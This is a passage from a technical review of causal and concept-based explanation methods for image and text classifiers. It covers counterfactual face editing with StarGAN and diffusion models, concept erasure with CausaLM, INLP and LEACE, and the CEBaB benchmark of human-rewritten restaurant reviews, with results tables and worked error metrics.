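For comparison, the researchers ran Grad-CAM on the three photographs and an aged version of the second woman's. This method colours the regions of a picture that most support the predicted class. It highlighted the man's chin and the area around both women's eyes. In the aged version, which the classifier wrongly labelled "young", Grad-CAM highlighted the forehead and chin. A heat map around the eyes does not show whether the classifier responds to wrinkles or makeup, or how its prediction would change without them. However, four maps judged by eye do not test which method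 is more accurate. The true effects on these faces are unknown, unlike those for the coloured bars of Goyal and colleagues.

### Accuracy or reliance

Changing a person's age is nearly the same as changing the class label itself, as in the positive test of Goyal and colleagues, so a probability of 1 mostly confirms that the classifier works. It doesn't show which features the classifier uses. If StarGAN changed both the wrinkles and the jawline, a classifier that relied on either one would get the same result. The value of 0.121 is harder to interpret, because either the classifier failed to recognise an old face or StarGAN failed to generate one.

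Questions about other concepts are more informative. Across the test photographs that the classifier labelled "young", Bjøru and colleagues found these average probabilities of a change to "old":

| Change | Probability |
|---|---|
| Make the person old | 0.972 |
| Add grey hair | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove makeup | 0.000 |

The figure for grey hair comes from 1,505 photographs and differs greatly between men (0.580) and women (0.181). This suggests that the classifier relies on hair colour, and more so for men. Glasses have almost no effect by themselves, but they were enough to change the prediction for the aged version of the second woman, so their effect seems to depend on the rest of the face.

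Part of the effect of grey hair may come from the generator. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that StarGAN's grey-haired pictures are lower quality, probably because CelebA contains few examples. A control could change the hair to another colour that has little to do with age. If that also made the classifier switch to "old", redrawing the hair would explain part of the effect.

StarGAN can also alter a face when no concept has changed. It learned age as two categories, so a person near the boundary may come out looking younger or older than in the photograph. If the investigator adds glasses and the label flips, they may attribute the flip to the glasses when the change in apparent age caused it. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), an earlier method that combines a causal model with an image generator, compares its edited images with a regenerated version of the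 original. Using a regenerated image as the baseline would remove much of this error.

### If the graph is wrong

A missing arrow can change the answer completely, as the drop from 0.121 to 0 shows, and an extra arrow can distort it just as much. If the graph had an arrow from age to gender because the two are correlated in CelebA, making a woman old would also give her some chance of becoming a man.

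*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) uses handwritten digits, in which stroke thickness affects brightness, to demonstrate the problem. Its method finds the most similar circumstances that would have produced a given change, instead of using do(). When the researchers reversed the arrow between thickness and brightness, the counterfactual digits no longer followed the relation that had generated the data.

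Bjøru and colleagues propose an interval for cases where the equations are unknown. For the second woman, it runs from 0.121 to 0.138 and contains the answer from every set of equations compatible with the graph and the data. The interval assumes that the graph is correct, so a narrow interval is no evidence that the arrows are right. The graph without arrows, for example, gives an answer of 0, which lies outside the interval.

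On average, ignoring the graph's arrows lowered the effect of age on the age classifier only from 0.972 to 0.966. The graph mattered more for a second classifier, which labels faces "attractive" or "not attractive". For young women without makeup whom this classifier labelled "not attractive", adding makeup changed the label with probability 0.410 when the graph let makeup affect the appearance of a pointy nose and arched eyebrows, and 0.353 when it did not. If those features are only correlated with makeup in the photographs, 0.353 is the better estimate.

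Some of these concepts are also poorly defined. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two people independently labelled 1,000 of the photographs. They disagreed about glasses in 3 cases, about youth in 169 and about pointy noses in 490, close to the 500 expected from coin tosses. Bjøru and colleagues report that giving young women a pointy nose changes the label to "attractive" with probability 0.350, but it is unclear which noses count as pointy.

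*Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) proposes using large pretrained models for every step. One infers the concepts in a picture and their causal relations, another works out the consequences of an intervention, and a third generates the resulting image. This would save a lot of labour, but someone would still have to check the inferred causal relations.

### If the vocabulary is incomplete

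Leaving out a concept does not always distort the answer. Wrinkles are a consequence of age, and StarGAN tends to draw them when it ages a face, so they contribute to the total effect of age whether or not the vocabulary includes them. Bjøru and colleagues use this to argue for total effects. As the vocabulary grows to include more mediators, the direct effect of age can shrink from the entire total effect to zero, while the total effect stays the same.

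In practice, this requires a generator that reproduces the consequences in the right proportions. StarGAN draws one picture per combination of concepts. If age were the only concept in the vocabulary, StarGAN would draw the second woman as old just once, with or without grey hair, and the answer would be 0 or 1 instead of 0.121.

A missing concept that correlates with age but isn't caused by it can confound the estimate, as with the autoencoders. If CelebA's older celebrities appeared more often in black-and-white photographs, StarGAN might remove some colour whenever it made a face old. Bjøru and colleagues trained the generator and the classifier on the same data, so the classifier could have learned to rely on the same correlation, and the explanation would then attribute the effect of the lost colour to age.

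They recommend a sufficiently extensive vocabulary, but each additional consequence with two values doubles the number of pictures. Ten such consequences would require 1,024 pictures per photograph instead of four. *MCCE* (2024) tries to correct for unobserved concepts statistically. It assumes that the classifier's raw output is a weighted sum of all the concepts in a complete vocabulary.

### Editing faces with diffusion

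Newer image generators use diffusion, in which a network learns to turn noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) explains how this fits Pearl's three steps. A program first runs the process in reverse, turning the photograph into a noise pattern that represents everything its labels leave out. It then changes the labels according to a causal graph, and finally removes the noise again under the new labels.

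The new labels often have too little influence on the picture, so programs exaggerate them. At each step, the network estimates the noise once without labels and once with them, and the program combines the two estimates:

noise = n(no labels) + ω · [ n(labels) − n(no labels) ]

A weight ω above 1 strengthens all the labels at once, so an edit meant to make a woman older may also make her look more feminine. Xia and colleagues give separate weights to the labels that should change and those that should not, which considerably reduces the unwanted changes. Somebody must still specify in advance which labels belong in which group.

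Regenerating an image can alter it even when no change is intended. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) found that a diffusion model preserved CelebA faces very well when it regenerated them once, but the faces deteriorated significantly after further rounds.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* introduces C-VCE, which puts a layer of named concepts inside the diffusion network. At each denoising step, this layer predicts whether the face is smiling, young and so on. To add a smile, the user overwrites the prediction for "smiling", and the rest of the network removes noise accordingly. C-VCE also calculates which regions of the picture most influence the target concept and pulls the rest back towards the original.

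C-VCE returns an edited photograph. In tests on CelebA, a separate classifier detected the intended attribute in 97.9 percent of the edited photographs, which measures whether the edit worked. As with age, the changed concept is also the predicted label, so the figure does not measure how much a classifier relies on smiling when it predicts something else.

An investigator could estimate the concept's effect by running the explained model on the edited photograph and on the original, then subtracting one score from the other. But the result would depend on how strongly the program exaggerates the new concept. The researchers tried five strengths and chose the one that best balanced successful edits with similarity to the original.

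The result would also depend on which combinations occur in the training data. C-VCE added beards to women successfully in only 1.3 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for a competing method. Bearded women are rare in CelebA, so C-VCE suppresses the edit. Someone using its pictures to study a gender classifier would therefore see almost no effect from beards.

### Minimal sets of concepts

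*Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, by Kim, Oh and colleagues, changes the model's internal activations instead of the picture. It calculates how much of each concept to add or remove to reach a chosen class. For a hippopotamus that a classifier had mistaken for a rhinoceros, the main changes were more "water" and less "field", and replacing the background with water corrected the prediction. Like other methods that search for the smallest change, this one does not give an effect size.

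Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, return sets of concepts without any amounts. They obtain a direction for each concept from CLIP, a model that represents texts and images in a shared space, and translate between that space and the classifier's activations. They then erase concepts, which means removing them from the representation of the picture, and check whether the predicted class changes. There are two kinds of explanation:

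- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are gone. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone is enough.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

"Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do the same.

Canizales and colleagues used vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, which have too many combinations to test them all. They therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so that they can test a set with one run of the classifier. In one case, even a limited search found more than 10,000 explanations per picture on average. Ten or fewer explanations usually covered all the pictures in a group, such as correctly classified cats.

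Some of the most widely applicable sets are strange. One for ships consists of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The classifier may respond to something sausage-shaped, or the erasure may be imprecise, because removing one concept can change the strength of others.

The sets do not contain effect sizes, because the test only records whether the class changes. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a score of 0.90 for "ship" and chooses that class if the score is at least 0.50. Erasing "harbour" lowers the score to 0.55, erasing "bay" lowers it to 0.80, and erasing both lowers it to 0.45. The contrastive explanation is then the set of "harbour" and "bay", which does not show that erasing "harbour" alone lowers the score by 0.35 and erasing "bay" alone lowers it by 0.10.

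## Training a language model to forget a concept

Investigators can also estimate the size of a concept's effect by erasing the concept and comparing the classifier's scores with and without it. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) did this for text classifiers. Feder had helped define CaCE for images two years earlier, but using a generator in the same way for text would have required it to change one concept in a review and leave the rest intact. The team judged that the text generators of the time could rarely do this. Human editors were slow and expensive, and even they would struggle to change the topic of a review or the style of a doctor's notes. The team therefore changed the language model's representation of the text, the list of numbers that the model passes to the classifier, instead of the text itself.

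### Forgetting one concept and keeping another

The explained models were classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. Feder and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a classifier that judges whether a political commentary is positive or negative:

1. Draw a causal graph and choose the treated concept, whose effect is in question, and the control concepts, which may be confounded with it. If the treated concept is the use of adjectives, the politician under discussion is a sensible control, because commentators choose different adjectives for different politicians.
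2. Make a copy of BERT and train it further, so that it forgets the treated concept and retains the controls.
3. Train one classifier on the original BERT's representations and another on the copy's.
4. Run both classifiers on each test text and compare their scores.

In the second step, the copy continues with BERT's two original exercises, guessing hidden words and judging whether one passage follows another. Two small networks also try to predict the treated and the control concept from its representations. Training adjusts the copy to reduce

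loss = L(hidden words) + L(next passage) + L(control) − λ · L(treated)

Each L measures how badly the model does at one task, and λ sets the weight of the forgetting. Because of the minus sign, the copy is trained to make the treated concept harder to predict. The training is adversarial because the network that predicts this concept keeps learning at the same time. For adjectives, the program hides all the adjectives in a text and an equal number of other words, and the network has to identify which hidden words were adjectives.

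Information about a concept may remain in the model even when the network used in adversarial training can no longer predict it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which newly trained classifiers could often still extract an attribute after adversarial training. Feder and colleagues therefore trained new classifiers on the finished copy. These predicted gender and adjectives only slightly better than chance, but did somewhat better on race and topics. Accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Leftover traces of the treated concept tend to make its estimated effect too small, while damage to other concepts tends to make it too large.

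A control concept also must not be a consequence of the treated concept. If a patient's depression determines which treatment a doctor recommends, a model cannot forget the depression and still retain everything about the recommendation. Feder and colleagues accept that their estimate then includes depression's effect through the recommendation, so it is a total effect.

To measure the effect on one text, they add up the absolute changes in all the class scores. If the scores go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. They then average these sums over the test texts. Unlike the CaCE for images, this number has no sign, so it does not show which class the concept favours.

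### Adjectives, gender and race

Feder and colleagues could compare their estimates with a true effect for three concepts, which were adjectives, gender and race. They measured the true effect by running the original classifier on pairs of texts that differed in the concept. For adjectives, they took product and film reviews and deleted every word that a program had tagged as an adjective, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". For gender and race, they wrote 42 templates and used them to generate 33,738 sentences about people's moods. For example, the gender counterpart of "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" uses "Dan" and "he", and the race counterpart uses "Nia", a name from a list of African-American names.

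They also made three versions of each dataset, with increasingly strong correlations between the concept and the label. For adjectives, the correlation was 0.06 in the balanced version, 0.40 in the gentle one and 0.76 in the aggressive one. For gender and race, it rose from almost 0 to about 0.24.

| Concept and version | True effect | CausaLM | Difference of means | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
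| Adjectives, gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives, aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender, gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race, gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

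CausaLM's estimates are within 0.04 of the true effect in every row. INLP, a way to erase a concept that takes less computation, gives estimates that are much too high. Feder and colleagues suggest that this is because INLP does not protect the control concepts.

The difference of means, which was too high for images, is too low in seven of the nine rows here. This is partly because of confounding and partly because the difference of means averages the scores before dropping the sign, so opposite changes cancel. For example, deleting the adjectives might lower the "positive" score of a glowing review by 0.2 and raise that of a scathing one by 0.2. The true effect ignores the signs and counts both changes at full size, whereas the difference of means would be close to zero for the balanced reviews even without confounding.

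A second correlational baseline compares the classifier's accuracy on texts with and without the concept. For adjectives, the baseline's value was lowest (0.012) in the aggressive version, where the true effect was highest.

CausaLM's accuracy for gender and race is hard to interpret because the true effect is measured by swapping a concept, while the estimate is measured by removing it. Suppose the original classifier gives "joy" a score of 0.7 for a sentence about a woman and 0.5 for the same sentence about a man, and the forgetting classifier gives both 0.6. Swapping the gender changes the score by 0.2, but forgetting it changes each score by only 0.1. The average change would still be 0.1 if the forgetting classifier gave both sentences any other score between 0.5 and 0.7. In the balanced versions, forgetting alone should therefore give about half the true effect, or 0.043 for gender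 and 0.007 for race. The estimates were 0.125 and 0.046, so most of each probably came from other differences between the two classifiers.

One such difference is that the forgetting classifier learns its own rule for the task. Feder and colleagues trained both classifiers on the aggressive gender data and tested them on the balanced data, where gender no longer helps. The forgetting classifier was right 97.1 percent of the time and the original 92.4 percent. This is useful if the goal is a less biased classifier, but it means that some of the change in scores reflects what the forgetting classifier learned instead of gender. The extra training on the new texts seems to matter less, since the team got very similar results when they gave the original BERT the same training without the forgetting. For adjectives, there is no mismatch between swapping and removing, because the true effect also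 comes from deleting them.

### Topics

Deleting a review's topic would leave the text unreadable, so Feder and colleagues could not measure the true effect of a topic. They used a statistical model that sorts words into 50 topics, and picked the topic most typical of film reviews and the one most typical of book reviews. They trained BERT to forget one of these and retain the next most typical topic as a control.

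The estimates were highest for reviews that matched the topic. In the aggressive version, the film topic had an effect of 0.605 on film reviews and 0.492 on DVD reviews, but only about 0.27 on reviews of electronics and kitchen appliances. The book topic had an effect of 0.656 on book reviews and less than 0.2 on every other category. Adding a second control topic hardly changed the film results, which went from 0.207 to 0.190 in the balanced version and from 0.605 to 0.607 in the aggressive one.

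This pattern suggests that the copy forgot the right topic, but it cannot confirm the size of the effect. Estimates that were all twice the true effect would show the same pattern. Topics are also necessarily confounded because their shares in a text add up to one, so a review with less of one topic has more of the others.

### Removing only the linear trace

CausaLM requires a new round of language model training and a new classifier for each treated concept. The investigator also needs the language model's weights, its original training tasks and the classifier's training data, so the method can't be used on models available only through a company's API.

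INLP, or iterative nullspace projection, is the method that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in *Null It Out*. It leaves the language model as it is and edits the representations it produces. A linear classifier, which predicts from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, first learns to predict the concept. Its weights define a direction w, which the program scales to length 1 and removes from every representation x:

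x′ = x − (w · x) w

Other directions may still carry the concept, so the program trains a new linear classifier on the edited representations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common value. Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on representations of single words that lean male or female. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent. But a small neural network, which can also combine the numbers in a representation non-linearly, still predicted gender with 85.0 percent accuracy.

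*LEACE* (2023) replaces the rounds with a single formula. It rests on a proof that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. Among the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the one that changes the representations least:

x′ = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result, which is the part of x that carries the linear trace. The method uses only averages and correlations, and was about a hundred times faster than RLACE, which finds the edit by trial and adjustment.

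The choice of erasure method can change the estimated effect. *LEACE* compares two methods by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time and measuring how much worse BERT becomes at guessing hidden words. INLP had its largest effect in layer 6, and LEACE in layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions from the representation and LEACE only 17, so much of INLP's effect may be damage to other information. Such damage may also have contributed to INLP's high estimates for gender and race.

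Using LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a larger language model, raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73. Another linear method raised it to 3.24, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The researchers conclude that they would have overestimated the effect of erasing this information if they had used only the other method. By the same reasoning, some of the increase with LEACE may also come from damage to other information.

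With a linear method, the investigator can run the classifier being explained on the edited representations, which avoids CausaLM's comparison between two classifiers. *LEACE* shows the effect of retraining in an experiment where a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies. The gap between its success rates for men and women was 0.198, and erasing gender from the representations reduced it to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, presumably because the classifier had found other information correlated with gender.

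Linear erasure can miss a concept that the classifier uses in a non-linear way. Suppose one number in the representation is 1 for half of the men, −1 for the other half and 0 for all women. Both groups average 0, so LEACE does not change that number, but a neural network can use it to tell men from women perfectly. Erasure that works across a whole dataset can also fail within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be undetectable across all professions but still detectable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main method, adds that when the averages are equal, a weighted sum of the representation's numbers may still rank one group above the other more often than chance. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) describes non-linear erasure as an open problem.

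### Does an erased representation match any real text?

Removing food from a restaurant review means not mentioning it, and many real reviews don't. But Feder and colleagues acknowledge that deleting gender from an English sentence about a person is not feasible, because words such as "he" and "her" carry it. Without gender, the sentence's representation may therefore lie between those of two possible sentences and correspond to no ordinary sentence. A classifier's score for that representation may not be evidence of how it treats real texts.

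Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can mislead. They built a tiny network that separates class A from class B, and shifted the representation of a B by the average difference between the classes. The network then classified the B as an A, but in one of their two cases this result came from a unit that is never active for a real A. The experiment would have seemed to confirm how the network recognises class A, even though the shift had triggered a different mechanism.

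Grant and colleagues found that three common ways of editing representations move them away from their natural range. The three did not include INLP or LEACE, but the risk is similar whenever an unchanged classifier receives an edited representation. The shift is harmless if it does not affect what the later layers compute. CausaLM partly avoids the problem by training a second classifier on representations that lack the concept, so its scores reflect a different classifier from the original.

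A possible remedy is to give the concept a new value instead of removing it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) uses the directions found by INLP to mark a word as inside or outside a relative clause, regardless of which it was before. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) keep the part of a representation that has no linear trace of the concept and predict the rest from texts that have the desired value. Setting a new value makes it possible to estimate the effect of a change from good to bad, which CausaLM cannot do.

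Lemberger and Saillenfest tested this on an extended version of the mood sentences. When gender was correlated with mood in the training data, they estimated an effect of 0.280, compared with 0.225 for rewritten sentences. Without that correlation, they estimated 0.013, compared with 0.159 for rewritten sentences, so their edit missed almost all of the change that rewriting caused. Some of that change may come from the new names rather than from gender.

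Another way to check an edited representation is to turn it back into text, as *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) proposes. Saillenfest did this with short biographies. In this approach, the man's and the woman's versions of a text share one erased representation, and the program can move from it to either version. The erased representation is a midpoint between possible texts and does not have to match one itself.

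The decoded biographies differ in more than gender. One man had a degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. His female counterpart had a degree from "Mercyhurst College in South Carolina" and a doctorate from "Eric University in Pennsylvania". Across 628 biographies, 85 percent of the gendered words matched the new gender, compared with 46 percent when Saillenfest shifted the representation by the average difference between men and women. But the shift kept the wording much closer to that of a correct rewrite, with a similarity score of 61 out of 100, compared with 33 for the other method. Decoding the representations of correct rewrites gave 79, so the decoder accounts for only part of the loss. If a classifier also responds to universities, the estimated effect of gender will include the effect of changing the university.

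## Restaurant reviews rewritten by people as a test of explanation methods

Feder and colleagues had ruled out human editors for CausaLM as too slow and expensive. In early 2022, Abraham and colleagues, including Feder, paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews, which turned 2,299 reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts. They named it CEBaB, for Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark, and it was the first large benchmark for concept effects in natural text. An investigator can run a classifier on a review and its rewritten version, then check whether an explanation method predicted the change in the scores.

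### Rewriting and labelling the reviews

The original reviews came from the booking site OpenTable, and one of the researchers had downloaded them in 2010. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were asked to rewrite a review so that one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unknown, and to keep everything else the same. "Unknown" means the text no longer reveals what the guest thought of that concept. According to Abraham and colleagues, the workers earned 25 cents per rewrite, or about $3,200 in total. The whole project, including the labeling, took less than four weeks.

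Five people then judged how each text described a concept, and five gave the text an overall rating of one to five stars. A label counts as the majority label if at least three of the five chose it. For 99 percent of the rewrites, the majority label for the concept matched the instruction.

In one of the original reviews, a guest found the food average and the service terrible. Three of the five judges labelled the food as negative, and most gave the review two stars. A worker told to make the review positive about the food changed "average" to "above average". All five judges then labelled the food as positive, and most gave the text three stars. These two texts form an edit pair because they come from the same original and differ only in the label of one concept. CEBaB contains nearly 9,800 such pairs.

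Abraham and colleagues trained the classifiers on 1,755 texts, each from a different original review. This prevented the classifiers from learning the concept effects directly by comparing a review with its own rewrites. They reserved other reviews and their rewrites for testing. If any version of a review had no majority star rating, they put all its versions in the training data, so most judges agreed on the rating of every text in the test set.

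### Effects on readers and on BERT

The table compares each concept's effect on human readers, measured by their star ratings, with its effect on BERT, which Abraham and colleagues trained to predict those ratings. All figures are average changes in stars.

| Concept | Negative to positive: readers | BERT | Negative to unknown: readers | BERT | Positive to unknown: readers | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
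| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

When a concept changes from negative to positive, food affects the rating most and noise least, both for readers and for BERT. Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. The largest relative difference between BERT and readers is for service, where the same change affects BERT's rating almost half a star more than the readers' rating.

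This difference may have little to do with BERT. If every average covered the same reviews, the effects of changing negative to unknown and unknown to positive would add up to the effect of changing negative to positive directly. For service, readers' ratings give 0.91 + 0.53 = 1.44 stars for the two steps but 0.98 for the direct change. The averages therefore depend heavily on which edit pairs they include. BERT's figures are more consistent, with 0.89 + 0.45 = 1.34 for the two steps and 1.42 for the direct change.

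### Three ways to measure the error

Explanation methods have to predict the changes in all five of the classifier's class scores, not in the readers' ratings. Abraham and colleagues compare the reference effect r, which is the classifier's scores for the rewritten text minus those for the original, with a method's estimate e:

ICaCE error = average of Dist(r, e) over all edit pairs

They use three distances, where ‖r‖ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

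cosine distance = 1 − (r · e) / (‖r‖ ‖e‖)
L2 distance = ‖r − e‖
norm difference = | ‖r‖ − ‖e‖ |

The cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects. It is 0 if they match, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The norm difference compares only the sizes of the effects, and the L2 distance depends on both direction and size.

Suppose a classifier has the classes negative, neutral and positive, and a rewrite shifts 0.4 of the probability from positive to negative. The reference effect is (0.4, 0, −0.4), with a length of 0.57. Three invented estimates score as follows:

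| Estimate | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, −0.1) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| (0.4, −0.4, 0) | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0 |
| (−0.4, 0, 0.4) | 2 | 1.13 | 0 |

The first estimate is perfect by cosine distance, although it is only a quarter of the right size. The third is perfect by norm difference, although it predicts that the review will become more positive instead of more negative. The second has an L2 distance of 0.57, the same as an estimate of no effect. In general, an estimate of the right size has a lower L2 distance than an estimate of no effect only if its cosine distance is below 0.5.

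### The methods in the test

The simplest method in the test is a baseline that Abraham and colleagues call approximate counterfactuals, a basic form of matching. To estimate how the classifier's scores would change if the food in a review were bad, it looks for another guest's review with bad food and the same labels for service, ambiance and noise. It then subtracts the classifier's scores for the original review from its scores for the other one. A separate classifier supplies the labels, so people don't need to label the review being explained.

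The S-learner replaces the search with a formula. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, use this name for a method that trains a single model to predict an outcome from a person's characteristics and treatment, then changes the treatment and compares the two predictions. In CEBaB, the outcome is the explained model's output and the inputs are the four concept labels:

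estimate = g(food negative, other labels unchanged) − g(food positive, other labels unchanged)

Here g is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each label and converts the total into probabilities. Because this conversion is nonlinear, the effect of food can depend on the other labels. For example, if the other labels already make a low rating almost certain, bad food can add little to its probability. But two reviews with the same four labels always get the same estimate, even if their wording differs.

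ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a model's predictions among several concepts. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, first define the completeness of a set of concepts. They measure how accurately the model can predict the labels if it receives only the information about those concepts, and rescale this accuracy so that 0 means chance and 1 means the model's usual accuracy. A concept's score is its average contribution to completeness:

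score of concept i = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S with i) − η(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other concepts, m is the number of concepts, and η is completeness. Suppose food alone gives a completeness of 0.6, service alone 0.4, and both together 0.9. Food adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.55. The score for service is 0.35, and the two scores add up to 0.9.

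This measures a concept's importance across a whole dataset rather than its effect on one review. Abraham and colleagues adapted it by replacing the accuracy with the class probabilities for a single review. They also adapted TCAV, using the size of its sensitivities instead of counting how many were positive. The remaining methods were CausaLM, INLP and the difference of means.

### The baseline's results

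The table shows the errors for BERT with five classes. The random method takes the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate counterfactuals | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-learner | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Difference of means | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
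| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues concluded that the baseline performed best overall. It had the lowest norm difference, and its cosine distance was within the margin of error of INLP's. They repeated the test with three other networks (RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM) and with two or three classes instead of five. The baseline had the lowest norm difference, or tied for it, in 11 of the 12 combinations.

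The baseline does less well on L2 distance, where the S-learner did better on all four networks with five classes. The baseline relies on a single review by another guest, whose wording can also affect the scores, while the S-learner averages over many reviews. Künzel and colleagues show that the best estimate of one person's effect, in terms of squared error, is the average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics. The L2 distance isn't squared here, but it also penalises large errors.

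Even the S-learner's L2 distance of 0.74 for BERT is probably only slightly better than that of a method that always predicted no effect. TCAV's L2 distance and norm difference are almost equal, as they would be if its estimates were close to zero. This suggests that always predicting no effect would give an L2 distance of about 0.8, roughly the same as the baseline's.

With two classes, the baseline's L2 error was 0.18 to 0.20, much lower than the next best method's 0.28 to 0.31. But its cosine distance for BERT was 0.75. One class gains whatever the other loses, so the cosine distance for each edit pair is either 0 or 2, and an average of 0.75 means that the baseline got the direction wrong for about 37 percent of the pairs. Many of these effects were probably tiny, since changing the service or noise in a review often leaves it in the same class, but cosine distance gives small and large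 effects equal weight.

### An uneven comparison

The methods received different information. The baseline and the S-learner used predicted labels for all four concepts and the new value of the concept being changed. The difference of means used only that concept's old and new values. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP used neither the labels nor the new value, so they could not distinguish between an edit that called the food bad and one that removed any mention of it. However, these four methods needed access to the model's internals or training procedure, while the baseline needed only its outputs.

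Giving a method the concept's new value is especially useful for restaurant reviews. Better food, service or ambiance almost always improves the rating, so whether a concept gets better or worse is strong evidence of the direction of the effect. This advantage would be smaller for a concept such as an applicant's gender, where the direction of the effect is often what the method is being used to find out.

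INLP's low cosine distance is surprising given how little information it had. A possible reason is that erasing the information that the food is good lowers the predicted rating, just as making the food bad does, so INLP can get the direction of the change right without knowing the new value. It would still underestimate the size of a change from good to bad, which fits its high norm difference. But for GPT-2 with five classes, INLP's cosine distance was 1.00, no better than chance.

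Abraham and colleagues leave open why TCAV and ConceptSHAP did poorly. One likely reason is that, when adapting TCAV, they trained its concept vector to separate reviews that express an opinion about the food, good or bad, from reviews that don't. The vector therefore points towards having an opinion about the food, which can raise or lower the rating. A vector pointing from bad food to good food would have been a fairer test. They obtained ConceptSHAP's vectors in a similar way, so ConceptSHAP may have had the same problem.

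None of the methods learned from the rewritten reviews in the training data. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) later used those reviews to train a method with lower errors.

### How good is the reference?

The errors are only meaningful if the rewritten reviews are good substitutes for true counterfactuals. One check is whether two people given the same review and instruction produce texts with the same effect. CEBaB contains 176 such pairs. Abraham and colleagues report that most of them differ by at most one star in their majority rating, and conclude that the noise has no major impact. But one star is about the average effect of changing the service from negative to positive. It would also be useful to treat one person's rewrite as an estimate and grade it against the other's. The resulting error would show how low a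 method's error could reasonably be.

Some of the rewrites also change more than the concept. In one edit pair, the first text says the guests hated their afternoon at the restaurant and the second says they loved it. The worker who wrote the second text had been told to hide the guests' opinion of the ambiance. Most judges agreed that the ambiance was now unknown, but the rating rose from one star to five, and CEBaB counts all four stars as an effect of ambiance. Another rewrite changed too little. A worker replaced the complaints about a pasta dish with praise but kept the guest's closing verdict, "Very poor, indeed". A guest who had enjoyed the pasta would probably have ended the review differently.

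Toker and colleagues raise this as a general objection. The workers edited an existing text, whereas a true counterfactual is what the guest would have written after a different dinner. Better food might have improved the guest's mood and made the review kinder about the slow service, or the guest might not have written a review. Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on CEBaB, also call the rewrites approximate counterfactuals.

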